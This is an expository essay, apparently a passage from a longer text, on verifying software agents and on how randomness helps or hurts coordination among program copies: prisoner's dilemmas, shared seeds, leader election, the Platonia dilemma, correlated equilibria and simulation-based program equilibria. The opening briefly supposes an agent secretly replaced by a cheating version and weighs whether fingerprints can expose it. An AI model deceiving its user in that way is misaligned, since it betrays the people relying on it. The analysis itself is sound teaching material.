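Bob gets 20 if he keeps an honest robot. If he secretly replaces it with a thief, he gets 100 if Alice doesn't notice and nothing if she notices in time, so switching gives him more on average only if her chance of noticing in time is below 80%. A promise to announce changes gives Alice little assurance by itself, because an agent that plans to cheat would break it. To check the promise, she could compare a fingerprint of the program she tested with a fingerprint of the one she is dealing with.

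A fingerprint of the code alone isn't enough for many AI agents. Vaid's experiments showed that what an agent has seen can change its behaviour, so the fingerprint would also have to cover the agent's instructions and memory. These can change with every task, so Alice would get constant notices, most of them about harmless changes, and would have to decide which changes call for new tests.

Notice of a change tells Alice which part of the agent's record still applies, but each change shortens that part. If an agent handles 20 loans a week and announces a new version every month, each version leaves a record of fewer than 90 loans. That is enough to tell a 99% reliable agent from a 90% reliable one, but not a 95% reliable agent from a 90% reliable one. The agent could update less often, but it would go longer without improvements and repairs. When a new version fixes a security flaw, waiting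 for Alice to finish her tests may be riskier than trusting a version she hasn't tested.

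## Coordination: where randomness hurts and where it helps

A software agent sometimes has to deal with an exact copy of itself, since a company can run thousands of copies of one program and two of them may end up negotiating. If the program uses no randomness and both copies receive the same information, they will do the same thing.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose each of two players can either take $1 or give the other player $3. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where giving is cooperating and taking is defecting. Each player is $1 better off defecting, whatever the other does. But they get only $1 each if both defect, compared with $3 each if both cooperate.

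Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, calls people superrational if they take into account that the others reason exactly as they do. Two superrational players in a prisoner's dilemma know they will make the same choice, so they compare the $3 each gets if both cooperate with the $1 each gets if both defect, and they cooperate. A follower of causal decision theory rejects this argument, as in Newcomb's problem, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

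Now suppose each copy tosses its own fair coin and cooperates on heads. The copies make the same choice only half the time. A copy whose coin lands heads learns nothing about the other coin, so it can no longer infer from its own cooperation that the other copy will cooperate.

The argument still works for the probabilities, because the copies share a policy even though they don't share a draw. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each takes $1 with probability 1 − *p* and receives $3 with probability *p*, which averages 1 + 2*p* dollars. They therefore do best by always cooperating, and if each tosses a fair coin instead, the average falls from $3 to $2. A single coin that both could see would also average $2, so the loss in this game comes from cooperating less often, not from failing to match.

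### A secret that copies share

In other games, the players must make matching choices. Suppose two delivery robots with the same program have to meet at one of ten stations to hand over a parcel. A thief who knows the program can wait at one station and will steal the parcel if the robots meet there.

| How the robots choose a station | They meet | They meet and avoid the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The program names one | 100% | 0% |
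| Each makes its own random draw | 10% | 9% |
| Both use the same secret draw | 100% | 90% |

The robots can share a draw by carrying the same secret seed and combining it with the date to compute each day's station. Each robot then knows where the other will be, while the thief, even knowing everything else about the program, has only a one in ten chance of guessing the station.

Each additional robot that carries the seed makes a leak more likely. If each robot in a fleet of 100 independently has a 1% chance of leaking the seed, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Sharing a seed also makes the fleet's total behaviour harder to forecast, as it did for the company with 10,000 copies.

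### When copies have to differ

Copies can also do badly because they match. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets $10 instead of $4. Copies that always cooperate still get $3 each, but if each independently cooperates two-thirds of the time, they average $3.67. This is because exactly one of them defects in four cases out of nine, and the pair then gets a total of $10 instead of the $6 they get when both cooperate. If they used a shared random draw, they would always match, so they could never average more than $3.

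Some tasks are impossible unless the copies differ. Suppose four identical machines form a ring and have to choose one of themselves as leader, perhaps to decide which may write to a shared file. They run the same program, start in the same state and have no names or serial numbers. Angluin proved in 1980 that they can't do this without randomness. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, gives a short proof for machines that work in step:

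1. All the machines start in the same state.
2. Machines in the same state send the same messages, so each also receives the same messages as the others.
3. They therefore all move to the same new state, and this repeats at every step.
4. If one machine ever declares itself leader, they all do so at the same moment.

More computing power or a cleverer program wouldn't help. The argument holds even if the four machines aren't all in the same state. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe a version in which each machine matches only the one opposite, so if one becomes leader, the other does too.

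Serial numbers would solve the problem, because the machine with the highest number could lead. Itai and Rodeh's solution uses randomness instead. It assumes that the machines know how many of them there are, and it works in rounds:

1. If *a* machines are still in the running, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*.
2. Each candidate sends a message around the ring, and every machine counts the messages that pass.
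3. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in the running, and if there are none, everyone who was in the running tries again.

With four machines, the first round produces exactly one candidate 42% of the time, none 32% of the time and several 26% of the time. The machines need an average of 2.24 rounds to choose a leader, which rises only to about 2.44 for very large rings.

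No randomized method can guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline. Aspnes points out that if one could, a programmer could fix all the random results in advance and get a method without randomness, which Angluin showed to be impossible. But long delays are very unlikely. The chance that four machines go ten rounds without eliminating any is about 1 in 90,000.

The machines' draws have to be independent. If they all used the same secret seed, as the delivery robots did, they would make the same choice in every round and never elect a leader. With independent draws, an observer who knows the program can be almost certain that the machines will soon elect a leader, but can't forecast which machine it will be.

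### The Platonia dilemma

In a puzzle by Hofstadter, a trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to 20 leading rational thinkers, who may not communicate with one another. If exactly one of them replies, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

If they all reason alike and don't randomize, either all 20 reply or none does, and nobody wins. They can do better if each replies with probability *p*. Someone wins if one person replies and the other 19 don't. Any of the 20 could be that person, so the chance of success is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

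This is highest when *p* is 1/20, so each thinker should roll a 20-sided die and reply only on a 1. The chance of success is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%. It would be 27% if they replied with probability 1/10, and 31% with probability 1/40. Itai and Rodeh's formula for a round with 20 machines is the same, but the machines can count the candidates and try again, while the thinkers get only one attempt.

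The plan depends on everyone obeying the die. Someone who rolls a 7 will win nothing by staying silent, but has a 38% chance of winning the billion by replying anyway, since that is the chance that none of the other 19 replies. If everyone gives in, all 20 reply and nobody wins.

*Scientific American* held a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. They would have done best as a group if each had rolled a die with about as many sides as there were likely entrants, entered once if it showed a 1, and otherwise stayed out. Many instead gave in to temptation and wrote down the largest number they could think of, and the prize shrank to a tiny fraction of a cent.

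### Traffic lights

The 20 thinkers could succeed every time if they had a numbered list of their names and could all watch someone draw a number from 1 to 20. The person whose number came up would reply, and the rest would stay silent. Each would have a 5% chance of the billion, compared with 1.9% when they roll separate dice. Nobody would have a selfish reason to disobey, because if a second person replied, nobody would win the prize.

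The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A random device sends each player a signal, and no player can gain by changing how they respond to their signal if the others don't change.

A traffic light is a familiar example. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 10, one who waits gets nothing, and if both go they crash and lose 90 each. Without a light, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same policy has each going 10% of the time. They then both wait 81% of the time, crash 1% of the time and gain nothing on average. If a light shows one driver green and the other red, and each is equally likely to get green, each gains 5 on average and they never crash. Neither has a reason to stop on green or go on red if the other obeys the light.

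Neither driver can predict who will go first tomorrow, but each needs only to see the light in time and to know that the other will follow the policy "go on green, stop on red". Both drivers gain from knowing the result of each draw, whereas the guard with two gates had to hide it.

Players can do better when each learns only part of a random draw. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane. If both pull over, each driver gets 6. If one pulls over and the other pushes through, they get 2 and 7, and if both push through, they get nothing. A public signal that names one driver to push through gives each an average of 4.5. Suppose instead that a device picks with equal probability from three outcomes (both pull over, or either one pushes through) and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to push through knows the other will pull over, so obeying gives 7 and pulling over would give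 only 6. A driver told to pull over thinks the other is equally likely to pull over or push through, so obeying gives 4 on average and pushing through gives 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

### Programs that simulate each other

Programs can also coordinate by examining each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. One early proposal was a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get $3 each, and neither can gain by submitting anything else.

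That solution is fragile. As Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, even an extra space in one version would make both programs defect. A more flexible program would run the other one and copy its choice. But if both players submit such a program, A runs B, the simulated B runs A, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small amount of randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both players submit it and *e* is 10%, then A runs as follows:

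1. A makes a random draw. With probability 10% it cooperates at once, and otherwise it starts a simulation of B.
2. The simulated B makes its own draw, and either cooperates at once or starts a simulation of A.
3. This continues until one of the simulated programs draws the instruction to cooperate outright.
4. The program that was simulating it copies that choice, and so does each program further up the chain, until the real A cooperates.

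B runs a separate chain that ends the same way. Each program in a chain has a 10% chance of being the last, so the average chain contains 1/*e* = 10 programs, including the real one. The chance that a chain contains more than 50 is about 0.5%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. Although the draws are private and the two chains usually differ in length, both programs always cooperate, and the randomness affects only how long they take.

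A program that always defects gets $1 every time and another $3 on the 10% of occasions when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright. That averages $1.30, compared with $3 for cooperating. Defecting only occasionally doesn't pay either. A program that defects on a random share *d* of occasions gains an average of *d* dollars from defecting, but the other program copies a simulated defection on a share (1 − *e*)*d* of occasions, and each of these costs the defector $3. Defecting is profitable only if 3(1 − *e*) is less than 1, so *e* must be above 2/3. Bob's robot, by contrast, could defect one time in six because Alice would trust any robot from which she expected to gain.

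Lowering *e* to 1% reduces a constant defector's average payoff to $1.03 but lengthens the average chain to 100 programs. Oesterheld told Filan that a clever compiler could avoid running most of them by determining in advance how the chain must end.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. His program does this within a single game, with the simulations in place of earlier rounds. Some researchers have proposed programs of a very different design, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that his program and several of these cooperate with one another.

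### Three or more programs

Oesterheld's method may never halt when a program has to simulate two others. If *e* is 10%, each program starts an average of 1.8 new simulations, so simulations multiply faster than they finish. The process then has only an 11% chance of ever halting.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program cooperates outright if the first number is below *e*. Otherwise it simulates the programs, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list. All the simulations stop at the same number on the list, so the process is certain to end. Many simulations are duplicates, so a program can save time by storing their results. With three programs and 20 levels of simulation, this cuts the number of simulations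 from billions to 60.

The simulations with shorter lists act as the earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. A program that defects in one round can expect the others to punish it in the next, and it can't tell which round is the real one. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

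Without a shared list, this is no longer true. In their example, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If any defect, the first two defectors in order of rank take 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third one does. The threat of two lawyers would therefore deter a defector, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop anyone.

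Suppose the highest-ranking pirate's program uses private randomness to defect 75% of the time. The other two can still simulate it, but each has to use their own random numbers, so each sees a defection 75% of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. They both hire lawyers at the same time only 56% of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they defect instead, he still averages 10.66, so he has no reason to cooperate every time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared source of randomness, no programs that learn about one another only through simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating.

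The pirates need a common draw because their punishment works only if two of them act together. Private randomness is enough for the players in the prisoner's dilemma, because one player's defection costs the other $3 whatever anyone else does. Cooper and colleagues show that it is enough in every game of this kind, where each player's action raises or lowers everyone's payoff by a fixed amount. In both cases the players rely on knowing how the other programs respond, but they don't have to forecast a particular run.

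Shared randomness also has drawbacks. The programs have to agree on which random numbers to use, and Cooper and colleagues' programs treat any use of private randomness as grounds for punishment, since it could conceal a defection. Oesterheld and Filan discuss what happens if one of the programs has to choose a password. If it uses the shared random numbers, the others can work out the password, and only the threat of punishment stops them from using it. If it draws the password privately, the others may punish it, unless they have agreed beforehand to exempt passwords.
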